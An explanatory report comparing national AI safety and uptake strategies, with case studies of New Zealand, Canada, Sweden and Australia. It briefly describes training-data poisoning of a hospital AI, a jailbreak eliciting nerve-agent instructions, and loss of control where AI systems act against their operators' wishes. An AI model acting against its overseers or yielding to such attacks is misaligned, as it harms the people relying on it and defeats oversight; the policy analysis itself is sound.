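# National AI safety strategies: what they should cover and how they differ from general AI strategies

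## What a national AI strategy is, and what AI safety means in policy

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for artificial intelligence (AI) across the country, usually with goals, measures and funding. Most aim to increase uptake, with more trained people, more computing power, more companies and ministries using AI, and more income from it. An uptake strategy is a plan with those aims, or the part of a wider plan that pursues them. A safety strategy is a government's plan to prevent serious harm from AI, limit the harm that happens anyway and recover from it. A government can publish it alone or as part of a broader document. Any country with an uptake strategy has to decide whether to adopt a safety strategy as well, and what to put in it.

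### Strategies, laws, budgets and guidance

Ministries typically write national AI strategies, sometimes after outsiders have pressed for one. Britain's AI Council, set up in 2019 with advisers from industry, universities and the public sector, called for a national strategy and in 2021 published 16 recommendations (Global Government Forum, *AI strategies across the Five Eyes nations*, 2024). The government published its ten-year strategy that September. Many governments also set up an oversight body, an expert group and a way to check progress. *The state of implementation of the OECD AI Principles four years on* (OECD, 2023) surveys these arrangements.

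In *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023) compared 34 countries' plans under six headings: data, algorithms, governance, capacity development, industries and public services. Research funding and education appeared in every plan. Security and risk came under governance, along with matters such as intellectual property. The United States rated high on all six and Canada low on all six. Denford and colleagues called the plans "heavily aspirational" and doubted that any country would carry out everything in its plan.

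A strategy doesn't create legal duties by itself. Only a law can do that, but a law can also require a government to have a strategy. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, Japan has a law on AI research and use that requires the government to draw up an AI Basic Plan and puts a headquarters led by the prime minister in charge of coordination. The Japanese government would break the law if it dropped its plan, whereas a government whose strategy isn't backed by statute can let it lapse without telling anyone.

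A strategy also does not release money. Canada's dates from 2017, but much of the funding that Global Government Forum lists for it came through the 2021 federal budget, including CAN$208 million over ten years for talent and research and CAN$8.6 million over five years for technical standards. The ratio between these sums is a better measure of priorities than the order of the strategy's chapters, though an imperfect one, because standards work naturally costs less. The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026), which ranked 195 governments, found that long-term direction was increasingly common but that dedicated funding was still missing in many places.

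Regulators and ministries also issue guidance, which is narrower still and explains to companies how to follow existing law or good practice. New Zealand's government issued voluntary guidance for businesses alongside its strategy and relied on existing privacy and consumer law for binding rules, according to *New Zealand created its AI Strategy and Guidance products*, an article on OECD.AI, the OECD's policy site. The site's database *National AI policies & strategies* (2021) lists more than 1,000 AI policy initiatives from 69 countries, territories and the EU, or roughly 14 each. A national strategy is one of these initiatives, though often the only one that covers the whole country and every ministry.

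### From Canada to New Zealand

Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and other rich countries soon followed. By 2023, two thirds of developed economies had a strategy, compared with 30% of developing countries and 12% of the least developed, according to UN figures reported by eTrade for all, a trade and development partnership. Emerging economies produced more than half of the new strategies in 2024, and Stanford HAI lists Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica among the countries that recently adopted one. In July 2025, New Zealand became the last OECD member to publish a strategy.

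These counts are less certain than they seem. Denford and colleagues already counted New Zealand and Mexico among their 34 countries in 2023, whereas Stanford HAI lists Mexico's strategy as still in development. The sources probably differ because researchers disagree about what qualifies as a strategy. When Global Government Forum looked for New Zealand's AI strategy in mid-2024, it found a 2022 action plan for a general digital strategy, with some passages on AI. Stanford HAI also warns that its map shows what governments have published and should be read as a record of their intentions, which they may not have carried out.

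### Safety, security and responsible AI

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm. Under this definition, a hospital's AI system fails on safety if it misses a tumour because of a flaw in an X-ray image.

If an intruder adds false examples to the system's training data so that it gets certain diagnoses wrong, or steals the patients' records, Lin and colleagues class this as a security failure because the attack is deliberate.

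Or suppose that nobody attacks the system and it performs well on average, but it misses more tumours in women because its developer trained it mostly on scans of men. People usually call this an issue of responsible or ethical AI, a term that covers fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. These concerns include, for example, whether a patient can find out that a machine read her scan and whom she can hold to account for the result.

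The three cases overlap. The patient whose tumour went unnoticed suffers the same harm even if the cause was sabotage. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe this as a security failure that leads to the kind of harm safety work exists to prevent. Stealing records breaches both security and privacy. Lin and colleagues count bias as a safety problem, so in their view the system that fails women is unsafe as well as unfair.

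The words are worth keeping apart mainly because the work is different. Accidental faults occur at fairly stable rates, which engineers can estimate from enough data. Attackers look for the weakest point and keep changing their methods. Qi and colleagues point out that if chance would trigger a fault once in a million uses, an attacker who controls the trigger can set it off every time. If the hospital tests its system on ten thousand old X-rays, it will learn a lot about ordinary errors but almost nothing about sabotage. For that, it needs people who will try to break the system, and they are seldom the people who run clinical trials.

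Other industries have long made the same division between safety (preventing accidents) and security (preventing malicious acts). In nuclear power, governments negotiated the two separately, and each field developed its own legal frameworks and habits of sharing information. The International Atomic Energy Agency has recently suggested that the two fields would benefit from working together more. In AI, the division could leave some risks unaddressed. Qi and colleagues imagine researchers who call for "AI safety" rules and assume these include defence against attackers, while officials read the phrase narrowly and leave that defence out. The US National Science Foundation did something similar when it ran a grant programme on safe learning systems that expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries.

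Governments use the term "AI safety" inconsistently, and some have changed their usage within two years. When Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, launched the country's AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as The Independent later recalled. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle told Parliament that the new name better matched the priorities the team had "always focussed on", which is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description.

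In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the centre, describes it as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. By contrast, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used the term in early 2026, writing that for India and the Global South AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness."

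"Security" has two meanings in AI policy. Lin and colleagues use it to mean protecting AI systems from attackers. The British government mostly means protecting the country from people who use AI to build weapons, break into computers or commit fraud. A hospital needs its AI systems protected whether or not criminals use chatbots, and securing every AI system against attackers would still leave the police to deal with crimes committed using AI.

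The broad senses of AI safety and AI security are the most practical for a national strategy. AI safety then means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether from malfunction, misuse or loss of control, and AI security means protecting against deliberate attacks that use AI or target AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments set in motion at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, uses a similar definition of safety. It calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2026 edition leaves out. The harms a strategy lists are therefore a much better guide to its scope than its title.

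### Frontier models, loss of control and the bodies that test for it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that it can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing images, unlike a system that only reads X-rays. The models that qualify change as the technology improves, so if a government writes a list of them into law, the list will be out of date within months.

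Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot readily stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They also describe a passive version, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose effective control, even without any system acting against their wishes. A tax office or a benefits agency could gradually reach that point without using the most advanced models.

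An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In one common design, the uplift study, researchers give some people an AI model and others only an internet connection, set both groups the same task and measure the difference in their results. This shows how much the model adds to what people could already do, which is usually what a government wants to know about risks such as help with weapons.

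An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models, studies their risks and advises the state. The British and American institutes have been renamed but still fit this description.

### Countries that build frontier models and countries that adopt them

Very few countries have a company that builds frontier models. The rest are adopter countries, which use frontier models built elsewhere. Iida and colleagues distinguish "model makers" from "model takers". Using data from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks published models of all sizes, Stanford HAI counted 1,618 models from the United States by 2025, 849 from China, 229 from Britain, 141 from France, 125 from Canada and two from all of Latin America and the Caribbean. Many of these models are small, so the counts overstate how many countries build at the frontier. Countries like Britain, France and Canada are in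 between. They have real expertise and some companies of their own, but most of the models their citizens use come from abroad.

A government that hosts a frontier developer has jurisdiction over the company, so it can demand documents, question staff and protect employees who report a danger. California did some of this in 2025 with a law requiring large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. The government of a country that adopts AI built elsewhere usually first deals with a model after its release, when a bank or hospital signs a contract to use it. If that country is a small market, carrying out a threat to block the product may hurt its own users more than the developer.

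An adopter has more power over how people use the model. National governments still set public purchasing rules and requirements for sectors such as health and finance, and Stanford HAI finds that countries have more room for independent choices in applications than in models or computing power. An adopter can also invest in resilience, the ability of a society and its essential services to withstand and recover from an AI-related attack or failure. How urgent this is depends partly on how widely the country uses AI, though attackers abroad can still target a country with low use. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

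If a hospital in Costa Rica uses an X-ray system that runs on a model from a company in California, the Costa Rican health ministry is unlikely to be able to inspect the model's training data. It can still make the hospital test the system on Costa Rican patients before relying on it, require staff to report its mistakes, and ensure that enough radiologists can read X-rays when the system is down.

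## How the aims and tools of a safety strategy differ from those of an uptake strategy

An uptake strategy aims to help businesses and ministries that would gain from AI but don't use it because they lack staff, information or confidence, while a safety strategy aims to protect people who get hurt when others misuse AI or rely on systems that fail. The table describes each kind in its pure form, though many real plans combine elements of both.

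| | Uptake strategy | Safety strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Organisations use less AI than would benefit them | People suffer harm from AI systems that others build, run or misuse |
| Aim | More use, higher productivity, more income | Fewer serious harms, less damage, faster recovery |
| Time horizon | Gains that build up over several years | Preparations in place before an event of unknown date |
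| Tools | Training, tax credits, computing power, guidance, removal of legal obstacles | Model testing, incident reporting, duties on developers and operators, backup arrangements, exercises |
| Lead ministry | Economy or innovation | The prime minister's department, or a ministry with security or technology duties |
| Partners | Companies, investors, universities | Safety institutes abroad, developers, security agencies, operators of essential services |
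| Need for secrecy | Little | Some, for weaknesses, attack methods and intelligence |
| Measure of success | Share of firms using AI, investment, productivity | Test results, speed of detection and recovery, recorded incidents |

If a training subsidy comes a year late, the country loses roughly a year of gains, but the same delay to a backup plan for the electricity grid may make the plan worthless because an attack could happen first. Safety work therefore has to begin before anyone can prove the need for it, which makes it hard to defend when ministers are cutting budgets.

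Safety work can require secrecy, which affects who can do it. A ministry that wants more AI use will publicise its success stories, but a team that finds a way to make a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent should disclose the method only to the developer. Such a team needs staff with security clearance and regular contact with the security agencies, and an economic ministry may have neither.

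A government can measure uptake by asking companies whether they use AI. Safety is harder to measure because no one can count the attacks that were prevented, and a year with few attacks may reflect good preparation or luck. A government can time how long a hospital takes to get back to work in an exercise, though this is a poorer measure of safety than a count of prevented attacks would be.

### Externalities and public goods

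Suppose an accounting firm pays $20,000 a year for an AI system that saves it $100,000 in staff time. The firm keeps most of the gain, so it has a strong reason to buy the system once it knows about it and can find someone to run it. There is some case for public money here too, because trained workers take their skills to other employers and companies copy each other's successes. A firm that adopts AI early therefore doesn't keep the whole benefit, but it usually keeps enough to make the purchase worthwhile.

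Now suppose the system has a flaw that lets criminals abroad hijack it and defraud strangers, with an expected loss of $150,000 a year. If the firm expects to pay $30,000 of that in compensation, it is still $50,000 better off and keeps the system. The strangers lose the other $120,000, and the country as a whole is $70,000 worse off.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Let B be the user's gain after its own costs, H the expected harm to others, and s the share of that harm the user must pay for. The user goes ahead when B > sH, but the country gains only when B > H. A government can bring these two conditions closer together by raising s, through liability law, fines or compulsory insurance. It can also reduce H, through testing, safeguards and preparations that limit the damage.

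Raising s is least effective for the gravest harms. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and local courts may have no power over a developer overseas. The victims of a cyberattack often can't show which AI system the attackers used, if any. For harms like these, a government has to rely more on reducing H.

Companies also have too little incentive to pay for testing. If a thorough test of a popular model cost $1 million and saved each of 1,000 companies $5,000 by warning them about tasks at which the model fails, the test would be worth $5 million. But no company would spend $1 million to save $5,000, and each would rather wait for somebody else to pay. Once the tester publishes the results, anyone can use them, and one company's use leaves no less for the others. Economists call something with these two properties a public good. Incident reports are similar, but companies have an extra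 reason not to provide them, because reporting their own failures embarrasses them and helps their rivals.

The market supplies some testing. Developers test their own models because they lose customers when the models fail, and auditors can sell their reports. But a developer has less reason to look for harms that its customers won't notice, and an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient.

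A small country can also use testing that other countries pay for. If Britain's AI Security Institute publishes a finding about a model, New Zealand can use it for free, which is probably the best economic argument for a small country to do little testing of its own. But this argument applies only to what foreign testers examine, and they are unlikely to check how well a model handles an emergency call in te reo Māori, the Māori language, or how New Zealand's hospitals would manage if the model went down.

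### New Zealand's strategy of July 2025

New Zealand's strategy, published by the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), is close to a pure uptake plan, as the government intended. The Cabinet paper for it, *Going for Growth*, from the Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, had the subtitle "Enabling AI uptake across the economy".

MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats low use of AI by businesses as the problem to solve. The share of larger companies using AI rose from 48% in 2023 to 67% in 2024, but 68% of small and medium-sized firms had no plans to consider it, compared with 38% in Australia. The minister's foreword puts the possible gain from generative AI at NZ$76 billion by 2038, more than 15% of the country's output. That estimate comes from Microsoft, which sells AI services. Training a foundation model can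 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so MBIE recommends that New Zealand adapt foreign models for its own use in fields such as farming and health care.

MBIE identifies four barriers to uptake and pairs each with a measure. Some businesses are unsure how the law applies to AI, so the government promises stable policy and light-touch regulation. Others worry about complexity, ethics and risk, so it published voluntary guidance. Many don't see what AI would do for them, and MBIE hopes the strategy itself will interest them. The last barrier is a shortage of skills, which 43% of non-users in one survey gave as their main reason for not using AI. To address it, MBIE lists NZ$388 million from the 2025 budget for tuition subsidies, science and technology courses and extra enrolments, though this money supports tertiary education in general.

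The strategy therefore treats risk mainly as something that deters businesses from adopting AI. It discusses risk under the heading "Perceived complexity, ethics, and risk", and MBIE attributes some of the doubt about AI's value to media coverage of misuse and "dystopian scenarios". This makes sense in an uptake plan, because fear slows adoption whether or not it is justified. A safety strategy would have to start by assessing which fears are justified.

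The government relies on existing law to protect against actual harm, and will update it "as and when needed". It has also adopted the OECD's AI Principles, one of which covers robustness, security and safety, but MBIE thinks the principles require no rules beyond existing law. The laws it names deal with personal data, purchases and discrimination. Criminal law covers hacking, but convicting someone who attacked the power grid does not restore the electricity supply.

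A safety strategy would have had to add at least the following:

- an assessment of which serious harms from AI New Zealand faces and how likely they are;
- a named body to watch for new risks, and a statement of what evidence would lead ministers to change the law;
- access to test results from safety institutes abroad, and local tests for uses that matter in New Zealand;
- a way for companies and agencies to report AI incidents, and somebody to act on the reports;
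- backup arrangements for hospitals, banks and utilities that come to depend on AI;
- money and staff for all of this.

The strategy contains none of these, and only the second has much to do with new rules for business. Ministers could have promised companies light regulation and still paid for tests and backup plans.

Some of the work may be going on elsewhere. A 2024 Cabinet paper from the Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence*, describes a separate programme, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, on the national security risks of sensitive technologies, including AI. New Zealand had thus already divided the work much as the table does, with growth in an economic ministry and security at the centre of government. But the 2025 strategy doesn't mention the security programme, so a hospital or power company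 that hasn't heard of it elsewhere can't plan around it.

### The case for a light touch, and its critics

Judith Collins, then the minister responsible, set out the government's reasoning in the 2024 Cabinet paper. Existing laws mostly apply whatever technology a company uses, so if a bank can't lawfully turn down an applicant, it doesn't matter whether a clerk or a model made the decision. AI also has so many uses that rules against "speculated harms" could restrict harmless ones and reduce productivity. If a problem appears, the government can respond with guidance, industry codes, technical standards or audit requirements, all of which are quicker than passing an AI Act. Businesses may also put off investing if they don't know what rules are coming.

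Some of the evidence for that last point doesn't support it well. Under the heading of regulatory uncertainty, the Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology cites a survey in which 78% of small businesses in New Zealand were concerned that AI was outpacing regulation, but a promise of few new rules is unlikely to reassure them. In the strategy, MBIE adds that countries with clear strategies and supportive policies "consistently outperform" those with fragmented or restrictive ones, and cites Denford and colleagues. But their cluster analysis compared what plans contain, which doesn't show how well the countries did afterwards.

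The government had better support from the Privacy Commissioner, whom officials consulted in 2024. He agreed that New Zealand didn't yet need an AI-specific law, but warned that the planned work would take too long because organisations were already making decisions about AI without clear guidance. The guidance for businesses came out about a year later.

Andrew Lensen, who teaches artificial intelligence at Victoria University of Wellington, was a persistent critic of New Zealand's AI strategy. In *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'*, he objected that there were few barriers to remove, that the government offered companies no new money, and that its guidance on responsible use was entirely voluntary. He called the strategy "essentially silent" on deepfakes, bias, opaque decisions about jobs and loans, and AI-generated material that misleads voters, and noted that it never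 mentions the Treaty of Waitangi, the country's founding agreement between Māori and the Crown. He recommended instead the European Union's approach, which bans a few uses, puts strict duties on high-risk ones such as recruitment, and leaves most of the rest alone.

MBIE refers to bias and human oversight, and devotes a case study to the misuse of Māori cultural knowledge in training data, so "essentially silent" is a little harsh. But it attaches no duties to any of this, which is the substance of Lensen's complaint.

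Lensen and other experts followed up with an open letter calling for AI regulation and a public body for responsible AI. Nine months later, McGavin, Lensen and Mudgway (2026) wrote in *NZ's approach to AI continues to favour slop over substance* that almost nothing had changed. They cited figures showing that 81% of New Zealanders think AI regulation is necessary and only 34% are willing to trust AI, and argued that large technology companies will do nothing to protect New Zealanders unless somebody makes them. This is the externality argument applied to a small market, where s is low because the companies are far away and have little to lose.

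Most of these criticisms concern responsible AI. A government could accept nearly all of them and still have no plan for a cyberattack that uses AI or for the failure of a model its hospitals rely on. Some of the critics want to keep the emphasis on responsible AI. *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes the law lecturer Cassandra Mudgway, who is wary of putting frontier models at the centre of the safety debate because sexualised deepfakes are already hurting people. She is right that those harms don't depend on more capable models. But they require different measures, mainly criminal law and duties on online platforms, and a country can adopt these without delaying its preparations for larger harms.

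### The 2026 election

By the general election of November 2026, most parties had addressed AI. According to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026), the governing National Party stood by the strategy. Its technology spokesperson, Penny Simmonds, called the strategy "proportionate to the risks that are there", warned against regulating hypothetical scenarios, and said New Zealand should be a fast follower of good practice elsewhere. National preferred to spread the work across departments rather than create an AI office or safety agency.

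David Seymour, who leads National's coalition partner ACT, also favoured following, because he doubted that New Zealand could influence how other countries regulate the industry, not because he thought the risks were small. In the Otago Daily Times' *AI enters election campaign arena*, he recalls learning as an engineering student that machine intelligence might one day reproduce itself and do harmful things "that we can't control". He still wanted somebody in government to monitor developments abroad, which a fast follower needs.

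Following other countries works well for rules, since a government can copy a foreign law fairly quickly, but less well for trained staff, tested backup systems and habits of reporting, which each country has to spend years building for itself.

New Zealand's Labour Party, the main opposition, promised more active government. Its *AI in New Zealand's Interests* sets three goals: to protect people's rights, safety and privacy, to help New Zealanders use AI productively, and to keep control over the country's data and choices. FutureFive's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) lists the measures, which include an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, an online safety regulator, a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography, payment for creators whose work goes into AI systems, and a fund to help small businesses adopt AI. Labour would also align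 its standards with Australia's and work with Pacific countries on safety and security.

Labour's plan mixes uptake and responsible AI measures, with only a little on safety. FutureFive's list of the measures includes nothing on testing frontier models or keeping essential services running. Labour intended to set up its proposed office with existing resources, and its spokesman, Reuben Davidson, couldn't say what the whole plan would cost. News Wire reports that the Green Party went further, proposing audits of high-risk algorithms, a ban on fully automated decisions in public services that make a substantive difference to people's lives, and an AI office that would grow into an independent commission.

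The election on 7 November did not settle these questions. The outgoing coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First won 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority, while Labour and its likely allies won 58, according to *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026). The other seven went to Opportunity, a new centrist party. Its leader, Qiulae Wong, had called during the campaign for the government to take the lead on AI standards, but the party's minimum demands, as reported in The Straits Times' *New Zealand PM Luxon meets Opportunity's Qiulae Wong ahead of possible pact*, concern competition, lobbying, health, climate and fishing.

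The Straits Times' *New Zealand acting PM Luxon to be acting finance minister* reports that the parties were still negotiating on 6 December. Until they agree, a caretaker government runs the country and can't make significant decisions on its own except in an emergency. The July 2025 strategy therefore remains in place, and will probably survive in some form if National leads the next government.

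### Safety in 74 national strategies

New Zealand doesn't seem to be unusual in giving safety so little room. For *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 countries and territories and found 95 national AI strategies. They excluded those that they couldn't obtain or that weren't in English, and analysed the remaining 74 and three regional strategies. A document had to be strictly about AI and cover the whole country, which ruled out general digital strategies and military AI plans. The sample doesn't include New Zealand's strategy, which they list as still in progress.

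The researchers read the strategies for recurring themes and turned these into a list of codes. They sorted the codes into goals (what a government wants to achieve), approaches (how it means to do so) and principles (the values it promises to respect). They then reread every strategy, copied out the passages that matched each code, and recorded whether the code was present.

Of the 74 strategies, 71 include support for national AI research and 68 a commitment to ethical AI. Building national capacity is a goal in 61, becoming a leader in AI in 59, and human rights in 23.

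AI safety isn't on the list of goals. The nearest entry is national security and law and order, which about one in five strategies (15) include. Faveri and Bhasin caution that many countries may cover this in a separate national security strategy.

Safety appears among the approaches and principles, but only as part of broader categories. "Ensure Safety and Security" is one of three ways to develop human-centred AI, "Safe and Responsible AI" is one of ten elements of ethical use, and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks" is one of six features of a regulatory framework. Faveri and Bhasin give no total for any of the three in their account of the results. They have codes for funding research, education and innovation competitions but none for funding safety work, so the study can't show how many governments pay for it.

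The researchers drew their codes from the documents themselves, so the missing goal is some evidence that few governments state one, though it may partly reflect how the researchers grouped their themes. They also marked each code only as present or absent, so a single sentence on safe AI counts the same as a funded testing institute. This probably makes commitments look firmer than they are.

The sample is also old. Of the 74 strategies, 46 date from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led most cabinets to take up general-purpose AI. Faveri and Bhasin note that newer plans give more weight to safety frameworks, and they suggest adding these to the list of codes in future studies.

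### Measures that serve both aims

Some spending, such as on training, helps both uptake and safety. An engineer who can install an AI system in a bank can learn to test one, and a manager who understands a model's weaknesses is better at both buying and supervising it. Where such people are scarce, as in New Zealand, uptake and safety work also compete for them. A testing team that hires twenty specialists leaves fewer for companies that want to use AI, at least until universities train more.

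Technical standards can more easily serve both strategies. If everyone tests medical AI the same way, a hospital can compare products before it buys, and a regulator can check them without inventing its own method. Secure computing also serves both. Companies hesitate to put customer records in a data centre they don't trust, and the access controls that reassure them also make it harder for criminals to steal data or tamper with a model.

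Public trust is the overlap between safety and uptake strategies that governments mention most readily. The Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology told Cabinet that mistrust was holding back the spread of AI, and Lensen notes that New Zealand came third from last among 47 countries in a survey of trust in AI. Yet he also told Mitchell that figures from AI companies suggest New Zealanders are among the world's heaviest users of tools such as Anthropic's Claude. People evidently use systems they don't much trust, so the claim that safety raises uptake needs better evidence than surveys of trust.

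The two aims can also conflict over what to tell the public. A ministry responsible for raising uptake has a reason to play down a bad test result, at least until the developer has fixed the fault, but a hospital that already uses the system needs to know about the result the same day.

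## How countries have arranged the two: one document, a chapter or a separate plan

Governments that want AI to be safe and more widely used have arranged their plans in roughly four ways. Canada treats safety as one part of a single strategy. Sweden and New Zealand each have a general strategy with little on advanced AI. Australia and Britain have added safety measures in steps, often through announcements. China publishes one document for growth and another for safety. No government appears to have adopted a document titled a national AI safety strategy or national AI security strategy, though one in a language other than English could easily have been missed.

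The choice affects which safety measures a plan includes. A minister who puts a safety chapter into an economic plan has to explain what safety does for the economy, and will tend to pick measures whose economic benefits are easy to show.

### Canada: one pillar of six

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), published in June and better known as AI for All, has six pillars: protection of Canadians and their democracy; skills; the use of AI by businesses and public services; domestic computing power and talent; support for Canadian AI companies; and alliances abroad. The government puts protection first, arguing that people won't use technology they consider dangerous, and calls safety "the most fundamental form of trust".

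Trust matters to the government because few Canadian businesses use AI. Statistics Canada found that 12% of them used it to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and that 14.5% planned to do so in the following year. Among small and medium-sized firms the share was about 8%, compared with 26% in Germany. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034. Starting from 14.5% in 2026, that would take an increase of almost six percentage points a year for eight years, more than double the increase businesses were planning. The Government of Canada's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a short version for the public, calls the third pillar "Powering AI adoption" instead of "Powering Shared Prosperity".

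The protection pillar contains ten actions, four of which concern law and democracy:

- a new consumer privacy law, with extra protection for children's data;
- online safety laws;
- protection of elections from AI-enabled misinformation and foreign interference;
- a review of the rules for the government's own use of personal information.

The other six deal more directly with AI systems. The government will spend CAN$50 million, the same amount it gives a programme for artists and other creators who want to use AI, to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which will track new risks, do technical research and evaluate models. It will also work on watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content, create a certificate for trustworthy AI products, and renew its funding for AI standards. It will work with the police and intelligence agencies to develop Canadian tools against fraud,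 extortion and cyberattacks. It also promises to work with frontier developers and other governments to protect critical systems from threats that advanced AI creates.

This gives Canada several things that New Zealand's strategy lacks, including a named body to watch for new risks and money to run it. But only two of the ten actions, the institute's expansion and the work with frontier developers, are mainly about the most capable models, and neither comes with a new legal power. If a developer refuses to let the institute examine a model, nothing in the pillar allows the government to require it.

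None of the six actions sets up an incident reporting scheme, although the government introduces them by mentioning "monitoring and reporting on AI incidents" as something that helps people choose safe systems. In this pillar, the government also doesn't ask hospitals or utilities to prepare for the failure of AI systems they depend on.

The government's reasons for having the pillar help explain these gaps. Canadians will see a certificate on a product or a watermark on a video, which may make them more willing to use AI. Hardly anyone will see a hospital's plan for working without its AI systems, so a ministry that values safety for its effect on trust has little reason to pay for one. If the test behind a certificate is too easy, the certificate could raise trust without making anything safer.

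As in New Zealand, many people use AI despite low trust in it. The government cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust, and half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. Yet Canada ranks 15th in the world for individual use, at 37%. The shortfall is in business use, which the government attributes to low trust and low AI literacy. If businesses are holding back for other reasons, such as cost, the economic argument for the safety pillar is much weaker, though the risks to Canadians are no smaller.

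The strategy sets far clearer goals for uptake than for safety. The government lists eleven expected results, including the 60% target for 2034, up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031 and a 3% increase in economic output. The result about protecting Canadians has neither a number nor a date, so there is no similar way to check whether the first pillar worked.

### Sweden: a general strategy with a clause on existential risk

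*Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026), published in February, replaced a national approach from 2018. The government wants Sweden to rank among the world's top ten AI nations, and organises the strategy around societal benefit, sustainable development, and competitiveness and innovation. The strategy has no chapter on the safety of AI systems.

The nearest thing to a chapter on AI safety is a passage on security and defence, which presents AI mostly as a tool. AI can, for instance, help the armed forces monitor a large and thinly populated country or help analysts sort through intelligence. The government also discusses threats, including disinformation, cyberattacks, financial crime and the use of AI to recruit children into gangs. In response, it proposes better media literacy and a police force that understands AI and can use it. These are reasonable responses to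 criminals who use today's tools, but they don't cover a model that malfunctions or acts against its operators' wishes.

The government covers more extreme risks in part of one sentence, writing that concerns about AI "leading to future existential risks need to be taken seriously", alongside worries about inappropriate use and effects on work. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. In the next sentence, the government turns to individuals, who need guidance on using AI, information about the rules and a basic understanding of how to use it securely. Public education may ease people's fears or help them avoid fraud, but it can't do much about a danger that starts in a laboratory in another country.

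In late 2024, Sweden's AI Commission, a government-appointed expert group, delivered a roadmap that included a Swedish AI safety institute. The government says it based its AI strategy on the roadmap and one other document, but the strategy's main text never mentions such an institute. The main text leaves specific measures, timetables and responsible agencies to an annexed action plan, so any commitment to an institute would have to be there.

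The omission is still significant, because the main text describes another new body in some detail, an "AI workshop" for public administration. The government will start building it in 2026 and wants it fully running by 2030. It will give agencies, regions and municipalities shared computing infrastructure, a place to develop and test AI systems, and advice on procurement, law and ethics. The workshop could make public services safer, since a municipality with good legal and technical advice is less likely to buy a bad system. But its main purpose is to get the public sector to use more AI, and the government gives it no role in studying the risks of frontier models. If Sweden wanted an institute, it could build on existing research, since the government counts AI security among the fields in which Swedish research leads the world.

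Sweden can leave more out of its strategy than New Zealand can, because it belongs to the European Union. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission enforces them, so Sweden doesn't need to write its own. But the government's main message on EU law in the strategy is that it should be simpler. It wants EU guidelines without unnecessary detail, realistic deadlines, and no new AI legislation until the relevant standards are ready. Sweden therefore relies on European rules for much of its protection from frontier AI while pressing the EU to make those rules lighter. The two positions are compatible if the parts it wants to remove are only paperwork, but the strategy doesn't identify which parts protect the public and should stay.

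EU law also leaves plenty for a national government to do. The strategy has the beginnings of a resilience policy. It calls for less digital vulnerability, continued access to foreign tools, and government control over the country's most critical functions and data, but it leaves open what agencies should do if a foreign provider withdraws a model or is attacked. The government also wants AI users to be responsible for both the intended and unintended consequences of their use. This would make Swedish companies that deploy AI pay for a larger share of the harm, but it would not change the incentives of the developers that built the models.

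The government will review the strategy every year together with its wider digital strategy. If ministers want a safety chapter, they could add one during an annual review with little extra work.

### Australia: a safety chapter, then a series of additions

Australia's *National AI Plan* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, December 2025) has three goals: to capture the opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. Each goal has three actions, and those for safety are to mitigate harms, promote responsible practices and work with other countries on global norms.

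The main new commitment was an AI Safety Institute, which would cover both "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how developers build and train them, and "downstream" harms to people when somebody uses a system. The institute would test models, share what it learned across government and advise ministers and regulators. Each regulator would stay responsible for AI in its own field, because the department expected existing laws to cover most problems. The department also listed reviews of the law on privacy, copyright, health care and medical software, and promised to consider how a major AI incident would fit into the government's general crisis framework.

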